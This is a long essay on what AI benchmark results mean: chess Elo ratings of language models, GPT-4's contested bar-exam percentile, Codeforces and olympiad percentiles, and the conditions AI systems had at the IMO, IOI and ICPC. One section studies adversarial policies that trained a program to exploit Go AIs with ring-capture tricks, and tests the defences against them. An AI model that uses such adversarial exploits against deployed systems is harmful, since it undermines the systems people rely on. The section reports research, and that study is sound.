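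Prompts also affect how well a model plays, partly by changing how often its moves are legal. ChessBenchLLM gives a model the position in two formats, along with all the moves so far and the model's own earlier reasoning. According to the essay, giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves on ChessBench from 8% to 73%. In earlier experiments that the software developer Simon Willison discusses on his blog (Willison 2024), three examples of positions with valid replies were enough to make a model play much better.

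Reasoning effort can have a larger effect than any of these. On ChessBenchLLM, the older Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at medium effort and 1,963 at high. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same increase in effort adds only 141 points, which is within the margin of error. More effort does not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating rises from 1,225 at low effort to 1,507 at medium and 1,587 at high, then falls to 1,495 at the highest setting.

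For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effort setting might explain about 140 of the 1,052 points between the lowest and highest ratings, or more if ChessBench used a setting below medium. Forfeits might explain about another 70, or more if the opponents were weak. The rest would have to come from anchors, prompts and chance, and separating those would require replaying the games while changing one of them at a time.

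The middle rating, 1,869, is harder to interpret. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, took it from the "Reasoning" table of the AI Chess Leaderboard website but did not give the anchors or the effort setting. It is 332 points below Bhaskar and colleagues' figure, and chance in their 32 games could account for about half of the gap.

Testing models on fixed positions avoids the problem of anchors because the score does not depend on any opponent. The research group Epoch AI (2025) used positions that have a single best move according to the chess engine Stockfish, and in December 2025 the best model found that move in fewer than 40% of them. To rank a model among human players, readers would need human results on the same positions.

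### o3 at 758 and at 1,686

Ratings of OpenAI's o3 had a similar spread a year earlier. Kolasani and colleagues rated it 758. Kaggle, a Google-owned site that hosts AI competitions, estimated o3's human rating at 1,686 in August 2025, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*.

Help with legal moves cannot explain the gap, because o3 had more of it in the test where it rated lower. Kolasani and colleagues let o3 request the board and a list of legal moves, while Kaggle's models had only text and no tools. But Kolasani and colleagues ran o3 at low effort and gave it no record of earlier moves. It also lost a game if it ran out of time or failed three times in a row to give a valid reply. Effort made some difference even against an opponent that moved at random, which o3 beat in 27 of 30 games at low effort and in all 30 at medium.

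The opponents also differed. Kolasani and colleagues used Dragon levels rated from 250 to 1,375. On Kaggle, the models play each other (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). The more than 40 games per pairing are good evidence of a gap between models, such as o3's 291-point lead over xAI's Grok, but they don't show how either model ranks among human players.

### When strength does not lie on one line

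Elo ratings are based on the assumption that a single number can describe a player's strength. If A is rated 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A would be 400 above C and should score about 91% against C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If three players each always chose a different move, they would all win half their games and get equal ratings, even though the winner of every game would be predictable.

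In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) produced such a loop in Go. They trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by having it play against a fixed copy. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but not see its weights.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. The researchers blocked this method and trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

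The second adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. When KataGo used ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Yet amateurs beat the adversary easily, because it plays badly against anyone the trick does not work on.

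No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. A 97.3% score would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo and above every professional, but its losses to amateurs would put it below them. Its rating would therefore depend on which opponents it played. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

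KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then lost all 50 games in one test but recovered after more training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer. The table gives win rates from both papers and from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

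| Defended program | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Original adversary, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another new ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
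| After nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Original adversary, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4% of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program took 4,096 steps per move. But each defence mainly stopped the attacks used in its training. Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

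### Where Elo predicts well

Defenders of Elo can point out that KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had studied it, yet Wang and colleagues know of no earlier use of these tricks. During those years, a rating would have predicted KataGo's results well, and it took a deliberate search to find an opponent against which it would not. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier research which argued that a single scale of strength describes results in games like Go better as players get stronger.

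Chess offers some support as well. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher used games against engines to estimate the rating of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct at about 1,750. ChessBenchLLM rates the same model at 1,643, using different anchors and prompts. The 107-point gap is close to what chance alone would produce. ChessBenchLLM's anchors have also played thousands of games on Lichess, so their ratings are unlikely to be far off.

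A rating from such a pool predicts results well against similar opponents under the same rules, but less well against new kinds of opponents. ChessBenchLLM's developer expects models to do worse against people than their ratings predict, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses. The network with 270 million parameters did better against people, but few of its Lichess opponents would have had a reason to study it the way the Go researchers studied KataGo.

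### QUEEN and general ability

Even an accurate chess rating measures only chess ability. Bhaskar and colleagues' paper is mainly about QUEEN, a model with 4 billion parameters and a rating of 2,697. The researchers estimate that it is about a thousand times smaller than the leading general models. QUEEN is rated 496 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives it an expected score of 94.6% in games between the two.

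QUEEN is strong because it contains a neural network from the chess engine Leela, which plays at a nearly superhuman level without search. The researchers connected this network to SmolLM3, a small general language model, and first taught the language model to answer questions about the board from Leela's internal signals. Then, over seven rounds, QUEEN analysed the positions that its best candidate moves led to, another model merged the analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN trained on the result. Its rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697. A version without Leela's network, tested before those rounds, was rated 514, the same as the model that lost every game.

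The rating may also depend partly on the choice of anchors. Four of the eight were versions of Stockfish, and QUEEN's training data in each round included positions from 6,250 of its own games against Stockfish. It might do less well against engines it had not trained against.

QUEEN's lead does not even extend to explaining chess. GPT-5.6 Sol graded how accurately each model's explanations used chess concepts, on a scale from 1 to 5. QUEEN scored 2.76, below Gemini at 3.30 and Sol at 3.61. Sol may have favoured its own explanations, but that would not account for Gemini scoring above QUEEN.

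General models show the same mismatch. On ChessBenchLLM, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct (2023) is rated more than 1,100 points above GPT-5.5 (April 2026) at any effort setting, although GPT-5.5 is far better at mathematics and programming. Training data may be part of the reason. According to an OpenAI paper that Willison quotes, the company trained GPT-4 on records of chess games, all between players rated 1,800 or higher.

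## Percentiles and who was in the comparison group

A percentile depends on the comparison group even more directly than a chess rating does, because it is the share of that group with a lower score. If more weak test takers join the group, everyone else's percentile rises.

### From a raw score to a percentile

When an exam board publishes all its scores, anyone can find a percentile by counting. If 620 of 1,000 people scored below 298, a score of 298 is at the 62nd percentile. Many boards publish only an average or a pass rate. Researchers then usually assume that the scores follow a bell curve and work out how far a score is from the average:

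z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

The percentile is the share of the bell curve that lies below z. For example, many US states license lawyers using the Uniform Bar Exam, which is scored out of 400. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) put the mean for first-time takers at 287.6, and his figures imply a standard deviation of about 35. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 298, which is 0.30 standard deviations above that mean, or about the 62nd percentile.

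A similar calculation shows what happens when the group gets smaller. If a share f of the group scored below some cut-off and drops out, someone above the cut-off moves from percentile P to:

new percentile = (P − f) / (1 − f)

The most common passing score on the bar exam is 270, and about 31% of first-time takers score below it. Excluding them lowers GPT-4 from the 62nd percentile to about the 45th, since (0.62 − 0.31) / 0.69 ≈ 0.45.

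### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. In its technical report, OpenAI gave sources for the percentiles on other exams but not for this one. A possible source is a footnote in a draft of *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, by Katz, Bommarito, Gao and a fourth author, who had run the simulated exam for OpenAI. The footnote put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile on a chart "from a recent exam administration", without naming the exam.

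The organisation that writes the bar exam does not publish percentiles, but until 2019 Illinois published percentile charts for its own very similar exam, which it held every February and July. Martínez found that GPT-4's score is near the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 68th on the July 2018 chart. He then estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time takers nationally and among the first-time takers who passed.

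| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February group is weaker because many of its members had failed in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the exam in Illinois were repeating it. The median score is about 264 on the February chart and 282 on the July chart, so a score of 280 is higher than 73% of February scores but only 48% of July scores.

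OpenAI's claim was about "test takers", and the July figure fits that description best, since July is the main exam date. Even that group includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of July takers nationally. Limiting the group to first-time takers avoids counting people again each time they fail. The last row answers a different question, how GPT-4 compares with people who qualify as lawyers, and a group chosen for its high scores will make any outsider look worse. (Martínez's abstract gives 48th for this group, which is the figure in his table for a score of 300. His results give 45th for the actual score.)

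The 15th-percentile figure for the essays is probably somewhat too low. To get it, Martínez removed everyone with an essay score below 135, which is half the passing total. But some people with lower essay scores pass because they do well on the multiple-choice half, and they belong in the comparison group. He acknowledges that it is implausible to assume everyone who passed scored at least 135 on the essays, but he expects the errors on the two halves to balance out.

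Even a well-chosen group may not have aimed for the highest possible score. In the New York State Bar Association article *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares the bar exam to a military fitness test. A recruit who has to run a mile in seven minutes has little reason to train for six. Law graduates likewise gain little from scoring far above 270, so their scores may understate what they could do, and a model's percentile among them may be too high.

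### The argument over the essays

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half of the test, and GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, very close to the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues found. The essays were harder to check because people had to grade them.

Official graders use a detailed marking guide for each essay. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's essays with "representative good answers" published by Maryland's examiners. The examiners say these are not average passing answers and not necessarily perfect ones, so outsiders don't know what marks they earned. Official graders also receive training and begin by marking the same 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, until their marks agree. Lawyers among the paper's authors marked GPT-4's essays. They reported no such training, and at first they knew which essays were GPT-4's.

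The authors had partly anticipated these objections. They gave blinded samples to independent lawyers, whose marks matched or exceeded their own. They also argued that any remaining error was unlikely to be large enough to change the conclusion that GPT-4 had passed. Martínez agrees that GPT-4 passed. Its essay score of 140 would have had to fall below 112, around the 4th percentile of first-time takers, to bring the total under 270.

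A much smaller error in the essay score would change the percentile. Martínez calculates that if the true essay score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. Its total score would be 289, close to the middle of that group.

Martínez also points to GPT-4's results on other writing tests, such as the 8th to 22nd percentile on AP English Literature, an exam for American secondary-school students. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because different groups of people take AP English and the bar exam. A better reason to be suspicious of the bar exam essay score is that it rose from about the bottom of the first-time takers with GPT-3.5 to the 42nd percentile with GPT-4, while GPT-4 did not improve on GPT-3.5 on any of the three writing exams he lists.

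According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th percentile as conservative because they had excluded high essay scores. Including those scores would have raised GPT-4's total but would not have made February takers a suitable comparison group. To reach the 90th percentile of first-time takers, GPT-4 would have needed a total of just over 330. If its multiple-choice score had stayed the same, its essays would have had to score at about the 96th percentile. Both sides agree that the lack of official score distributions makes any conversion difficult.

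### Casual users and olympiad contestants

Contests have the same problem. One common way to calculate a model's percentile is to count the share of entrants it beat in a given contest. Another is to convert its result into a rating and look up what share of the site's users have a lower one.

*CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the second method for the Codeforces ratings described earlier. The highest-rated model, o1-mini, was rated 1,578, higher than nearly 90% of users. Many people use Codeforces casually, so that percentile doesn't necessarily mean the model is close to expert level. In November 2024 the median user had a rating of 1,073, and the lowest 14% were all between about 350 and 440. Many in that lowest group had probably entered only one or two contests, since new accounts start at zero.

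The same rating on the same site can correspond to different percentiles. OpenAI placed GPT-4o's rating of 808 at the 11th percentile, but Quan and colleagues' table lists it at the 31st. They probably counted different sets of users, for example by including or excluding people who no longer compete. The choice seems to matter less near the top. OpenAI placed o3's rating of 2,724 at the 99.8th percentile, and it is also above the 99th in the table.

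*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared models with a much stronger group. It used 403 problems from 72 contests held between 2023 and 2025 in 14 programming olympiads, including the IOI. The olympiads were mostly for school students, and 46 of the contests had results for human contestants. Each model wrote eight solutions to every problem, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring one. GPT-5 did best, beating 81.76% of the human contestants on average.

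Zou and colleagues also used the contestants' Codeforces ratings to calculate a rating of 2,414 for GPT-5, which is well above the 99th percentile of Codeforces users in Quan and colleagues' table. The same solutions put GPT-5 at about the 82nd percentile among olympiad contestants.

OpenAI's o1-ioi ranked at the 98th percentile on Codeforces but at the 49th at the 2024 IOI, because IOI contestants are much stronger than most Codeforces users. Zou and colleagues found Codeforces ratings for 253 of that year's contestants, and the median was 2,116, which is between the 98th and 99th percentiles of Codeforces users. In 2025 another OpenAI system came sixth against 330 human contestants at the IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. That is also the 98th percentile, but it was a far better performance than o1-ioi's on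 Codeforces.

LiveOIBench's average of 81.76% also combines very different groups. Zou and colleagues sorted the contests into four divisions by problem difficulty, and GPT-5's percentile rose steadily as the contests got easier.

| Division | GPT-5's percentile | GPT-5's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (hardest) | 74th | 2,426 |
| 2 | 79th | 2,322 |
| 3 | 85th | 2,412 |
| 4 (easiest) | 97th | 2,583 |

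GPT-5's rating changed much less than its percentile, as it should if the rating corrects for the strength of the contestants. The correction worked less well for weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, at its standard reasoning setting, was rated 1,638 in the hardest division and 2,493 in the easiest.

One weakness of these ratings is that they use only the contestants whose Codeforces profiles the researchers could find. In a 2023 Canadian junior contest, those contestants had a median rating of 1,993, just below the 98th percentile of Codeforces users. Ordinary entrants to a junior contest are unlikely to be that strong. The keenest students may be the most likely to have a profile, or the published results may cover only high scorers. If they do, GPT-5's percentile for the contest is too low, because the people it would have beaten most easily are missing.

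Newer models have moved past most of this scale. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard of IOI problems, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 100% of the points in late October 2026, and GPT-5.6 Sol with 91%. These are raw scores, but a contestant could at best tie with the two leaders on the same problems. The top human at the 2026 IOI earned 83% of the points.

Results are less impressive when a model gets only one try. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with IOI contestants on three tasks, and the model had an advantage on only one. GPT-5.5 wrote a single answer at medium reasoning effort, while the contestants had five hours for the three tasks and up to fifty submissions for each.

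### Why the top percentiles hide large differences

As the Codeforces ratings showed earlier, a large improvement near the top may hardly change a percentile because there are few people left to pass. In the middle of a group, where many people have similar scores, a small improvement can raise the percentile a lot.

Quan and colleagues' table shows how uneven the steps between levels are on Codeforces. The last column lists how often, by the Elo formula, someone at one level should finish ahead of someone at the level in the row above.

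| Position among users | Rating | Points above the previous row | Expected to finish ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1,073 | – | – |
| 90th percentile | 1,603 | 530 | 95.5% |
| 99th percentile | 2,157 | 554 | 96% |
| Highest-rated user | 4,009 | 1,852 | over 99.99% |

The step from the 90th percentile to the 99th is slightly larger than the step from the median to the 90th, although it covers nine percentiles instead of forty. The last percentile spans 1,852 points, more than the distance from the median to the 99th. The formula is unreliable for such unequal contestants, so the final figure of over 99.99% is only a rough guide. Still, someone who has just reached the 90th percentile is about 2,400 points below the best user, which is four and a half times their distance above the median.

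GPT-5's rating of 2,414 was in the top 1% of users, yet it was closer to the median user than to the best one. o3 at 2,724 and Gemini 3 Deep Think at 3,455 were also in the top 1%. Reporting all three as "99th percentile" hides a range of more than 1,000 rating points. Adding decimal places helps a little, but each further decimal depends on fewer people, and once a model has beaten everyone, its percentile can't rise.

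Percentiles can exaggerate differences in the middle of the scale. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions of the bar exam, once with instructions that simply asked for an answer and once with instructions that included the context of the exam and several worked examples. GPT-4 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly with the plain instructions and 79.5% with the detailed ones. Its scaled score rose from about 150 to 164 out of 200. That moved it from the 64th percentile to the 87th among first-time takers, and from the 48th to the 82nd among those who passed. Near the top of the scale, a similar gain from 170 to 185 would have added only six percentile points among first-time takers.

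Even if a model's score rises at a constant rate, its percentile can therefore rise quickly through the crowded middle of the human group and then barely change as the model reaches the experts. A chart of raw scores or ratings alongside the percentiles would show whether the slowdown is real.

### Medals as cut-offs

Olympiad organisers award medals by dividing percentile ranks into a few broad bands. Zou and colleagues treat gold as roughly the top 10% of contestants. At the IOI, OpenAI's 2024 system narrowly missed bronze at the 49th percentile, so bronze there extends down to about the middle of the field.

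Each band can cover a wide range of scores. At the 2026 IOI, human gold medallists scored between 361.12 and 498.27 points out of 600. "Gold-medal level" therefore describes both a system that just reached the threshold and one that, like NVIDIA's, beat the best contestant by 37 points.

Medal counts can hide differences between models because they leave out how far above or below each threshold a model finished. In LiveOIBench, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B at its high reasoning setting both reached the gold threshold in exactly half of the contests, and they won a medal of any kind in 89% and 88%, respectively. But GPT-5 beat 82% of contestants on average, compared with 73% for GPT-OSS-120B, and its rating was 209 points higher.

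An average percentile doesn't show how often a system performs at a given level. GPT-5's average of about 82 is below the usual cut-off for gold, but the model still reached gold in half of the contests because its results varied. Readers need the results from each contest to see this.

Some medals in AI reports are based on fixed scores instead of human ranks. In LiveOIBench, Zou and colleagues counted the score needed for promotion from the lower levels of the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) as a medal threshold. At the highest level, they gave a bronze for 250 to 350 points and a silver for more than 350, while gold required matching the lowest score among the top-ranked humans. USACO supplied 22 of the 72 contests, so LiveOIBench's medal percentages mix human rankings with fixed score thresholds.

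### When researchers recruit the comparison group

Exams and contests already have a group of people to compare an AI with. For most other AI tests, researchers have to find people to take the test. Those people's results are called a human baseline, and the researchers' choices determine what "human level" means.

Many reports leave out the human baseline or describe it poorly. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 tests of how well AI systems understand images. An AI model located the relevant passages, and a researcher checked every entry against the source. Only 49 of the reports had a human baseline, and 47 of those gave a score for it. Only one report stated how much time its human participants had, and only one stated the screen resolution. If people had ten seconds to study a chart on a small screen, a model might outscore them only because it had a better look at the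 chart.

Reporting standards have begun to cover this information. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on AI models' abilities in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took the test, what qualifications those people had, and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also report the participants' scores, the resources participants could use, and any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

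A percentile from a small comparison group is very uncertain. If a model beats 18 out of 20 randomly chosen chemists, its percentile in that sample is 90, but its true percentile among all chemists could plausibly be from about 68 to 99. Beating 360 out of 400 would narrow the range to between 87 and 93.

A larger sample does not help if it comes from the wrong population. Testing 400 undergraduates could give a model a precise percentile among undergraduates, but it would not show whether the model knows more than a working chemist. Some newer scales try to estimate how most people would do, and a sample of 400 chemists would not show that either.

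## Time limits, computing power, attempts and tools

Even when the comparison group is well chosen, a rank is hard to interpret if the model and the people worked under different conditions. Developers often point out that a model had the same 4.5 or five hours as the contestants, but they can run hundreds of copies of the model at once, have each write its own answer, and submit only the best. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl compares this to several students working independently, then jointly handing in the strongest solution. She expects that human scores would also rise if the rules allowed this.

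If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is 1 − 0.99^n. That is about 40% for 50 attempts and more than 99.99% for 1,000. The 1,000 attempts can run side by side, so they may take no longer than one. The extra attempts help only if the system or the judge can tell which one is correct. Checking is easier for programs, which a computer can run on test cases, than for proofs, which someone has to read.

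### Time at the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six problems in two 4.5-hour sessions, with three problems per session. Each problem is worth seven points, so the maximum score is 42.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025) say in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the computation took two to three days. A student who finished a proof on the third day would have got no points for it. The score was good evidence of what the systems could prove with enough time, but it didn't show where they would have placed under the contest's time limits.

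A year later, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think solved five problems within the official time limit and scored 35 points. An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five and got the same score. Scientific American reported that 35 points was the minimum for a gold medal and that 26 of the 630 contestants did better, five of them with full marks.

OpenAI said in its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that the model worked "under the same rules as human contestants". It listed two 4.5-hour sessions, no tools or internet access, the official problem statements, and proofs in ordinary language. The list omits how many solutions the model could write before choosing one, because students don't need a rule about that.

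Going from days to hours was a large improvement, but the rise from 28 to 35 points is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems using difficulty ratings from Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that the 2025 models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. The newer models scored more points in less time, but the 2025 exam had no problem rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether they could solve in 4.5 hours a problem as hard as the one AlphaProof had solved in days. In the post *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), one of that year's graders, warns that the exam changes so much from year to year that it is essentially impossible to compare models a year apart exactly.

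In 2026, seven of the 666 contestants got the full 42 marks, and so did several AI systems. AFP reported scores of 42 for Huawei's Celia and for dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their solutions within a set time. Deedy Das, a partner at an American investment firm, gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and said all four scored 42.

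IMO scores no longer distinguish these systems from each other or from the seven students, even if some systems needed far more computation than others. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes dots-note-3.0 as the lightest model in its family. That suggests that each step of its reasoning took fairly little computation, but a light model can still use a lot in total if it writes very long solutions or very many of them.

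### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) shows most clearly how much the number of attempts can matter. Contestants get six problems over two five-hour days and can make up to 50 submissions per problem. They receive partial credit and lose no points for wrong submissions, so an extra attempt can raise their score but not lower it.

OpenAI's o1-ioi wrote many programs for each problem of the 2024 contest and submitted 50 of them. OpenAI also worked out what the model would have scored with a different way of choosing which programs to submit and with a much higher submission limit. The table gives the results from OpenAI's announcement, which sberens reposted on Codeforces.

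| Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | At random | 156 on average |
| 50 | Test cases and a learned scoring function | 213 |
| 10,000 | No selection strategy | 362.14 |

The score of 213 put o1-ioi at the 49th percentile, while 362.14 was above the threshold for a gold medal. The same model achieved both scores. It was already writing programs good enough for gold, but it couldn't reliably pick them out. A perfect method for selecting from the same 10,000 programs should have reached about 362 points within the official limit of 50 submissions.

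A commenter on sberens's post asked how the 362.14 points were spread over the six problems. The breakdown would be useful because the model could have gained many of the extra points from partial credit instead of complete solutions.

No person could have used the higher limit, since writing 60,000 programs at one a minute would take 1,000 hours. But the official limit didn't create equal conditions either, because it restricted how many programs OpenAI submitted, not how many the model wrote. For a human contestant, those two numbers are nearly the same.

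When another OpenAI system came sixth in 2025, it had the usual time limit and 50 submissions per problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that the system's design was much simpler than that of o1-ioi. It used several general-purpose models, and another model and a simple rule chose among their answers. Better models probably explain most of the rise from the 49th percentile to the 98th, though OpenAI may also have used more computation. The limit on submissions can't explain the rise, because it hadn't changed.

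At the IMO, a system can submit only one solution to each problem, so it must choose among any candidate solutions before submitting. In 2025, the models produced five proofs without a logical gap under this limit, which Epoch AI considers the more impressive part of the results.

The website MathArena disclosed its selection method when it tested publicly available models on the same exam. For each answer, a model wrote 32 solutions and then judged them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. MathArena did this four times per problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of these models, solved the hardest of the five easier problems when only the best of its four answers counted, which made that answer the best of 128 solutions. Epoch AI estimates that each knockout took 10 to 100 times as much computation as a single answer, and MathArena's testers said the method improved performance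 significantly.

### Running code at the ICPC

Tools can also make a large difference, but it is easier to give people and AI systems the same tools than the same number of attempts. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, university teams of three share one computer for five hours. At the 2025 finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, the best human team solved 11, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. Google's model competed remotely and started ten minutes after the teams.

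Ahmed El-Kishky, a researcher at OpenAI, confirmed that OpenAI's models could compile and test their programs but had no internet access (Willison, 2025). The human teams could also test their programs, so preventing the models from doing so would have made the contest less equal.

Three people with one computer can test only a few ideas at a time, while OpenAI had both GPT-5 and an experimental model generating solutions. The experimental model then chose which ones to submit. Its first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the hardest on the ninth. Being able to run code probably helped with those 11, because a system can discard a program that fails the examples before submitting it.

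The eight rejected submissions did not affect the comparison with the human teams, because the ICPC ranks teams by number of problems solved and uses time penalties only to break ties. Codeforces deducts points for each failed submission, so the same record could have lowered the system's rating there.

### Human help and what the organisers checked

The human help an AI system gets can be obvious or hard to notice. At the 2024 IMO, experts translated the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and translated the proofs back. Luong and Lockhart write that in 2025 Gemini worked directly from the official text. But Google had given it access to a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints on IMO problems to its instructions. Students also study old solutions and get advice from coaches, though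 they can't take notes into the exam.

The IMO coordinators who mark the students' work graded Google's proofs by the same criteria, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35. Three former IMO medallists graded OpenAI's proofs. According to Scientific American, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computation they used, whether people were involved, and whether anyone could reproduce the results.

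sragavan99 objects even to the claim that the solutions were "officially graded". In the grader's view, asking a few individual coordinators is very different from using a process that all the officials have endorsed. Another post, *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, says that no formal agreements or rules governed AI participation that year. These objections do little to undermine the score itself, since both companies published their proofs and any mathematician can check them. They matter more for the claim about equal conditions. A finished proof can't show how many failed ones came before it or whether someone restarted the system halfway through.

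The information for 2026 also comes mostly from the companies. Xiaohongshu told AFP that the rules prohibited human intervention and that it had submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading. AFP does not give the conditions for Das's four models or name a grader.

In 2025, one company competed on site at the IOI, supervised by IOI staff, while OpenAI competed online. According to the minutes of the contest's governing committee (IOI, 2025), on-site entrants could say that IOI staff had verified that there was no meaningful human interaction. Online entrants had to say that nobody had verified or supervised this, because the IOI had only "the honour system" to rely on. The committee also asked every company to describe all human interaction in as much detail as possible.

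Even the number of companies that competed online is uncertain. The committee's minutes mention two remote companies, which started an hour after the students, while IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025), from the assembly of national delegations, mention four. The assembly's minutes also list OpenAI among the new sponsors. The sixth place of OpenAI's system depends on the company's word in a way that a student's place does not, though none of this is evidence that anyone helped the system.

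After the contest, the IOI's scientific committee recommended accepting only on-site results in future. In an informal vote, delegations supported an AI competition by 32 to 1, with a strong push to hold it on site. The IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026) show that six months before the next contest, the organisers had still not agreed to hold an AI competition, and the scientific committee was asking for clear requirements.

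### What $1,300 of computation bought

Computation is the hardest condition to equalise, and contest rules rarely mention it. IOAI (2026), the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, wrote detailed rules for a separate AI contest in August 2026. Models got three problems on each of two days, with a six-hour window that opened when the students began, and 50 submissions per problem. Every submission ran in the same scoring environment, with a target running time of under 30 minutes. This equalised the computation for running a solution, but each organisation ran its own model and could use far more computation than its rivals to find one.

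Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is unusual in having published the resources its system used. Its ALE-Agent won an AtCoder Heuristic Contest in December 2025 against 804 people. Contestants write a program that searches for a good solution to a practical problem with no single correct answer, such as planning production in a factory. Better solutions score higher, so small improvements count and trial and error helps.

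During the four-hour contest, ALE-Agent made 4,773 model calls, or about 20 a minute, with 2,654 to GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Gemini 3 Pro. It generated many programs in parallel, summarised what had worked, and used those lessons to write the next ones. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 for the models. Its first submission, after two hours, put it in first place. It then competed for the lead with the eventual runner-up and stayed ahead from about the two-and-a-half-hour mark until the end.

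Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be difficult for language models. After reading the logs, he thought people were still better at building a good first plan. In his view, ALE-Agent won by combining reasoning with an amount of trial and error that no person could match. The agent also found a clever method he had not anticipated, so trying more variations of the expected solution doesn't fully explain the win.

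ALE-Agent had entered earlier contests in the series and often ranked highly, but this was its first win. Its rating over all of them was 2,592, which would rank 66th among active users. The win shows that the agent can, at least on some problems, find a better program in four hours than anyone else in a large field, but the rating is a better guide to how it would do in the next contest.

A win becomes less surprising the more often a system enters. A contestant with a 5% chance of winning each contest has a 40% chance of winning at least one of ten. If the developer announces only the win, readers will overestimate the system. They also can't tell from one contest whether the problem happened to suit the system. Yoichi Iwata, who runs the series for AtCoder, says ALE-Agent has done especially well in short contests, so a four-hour win is weak evidence about two-week contests.

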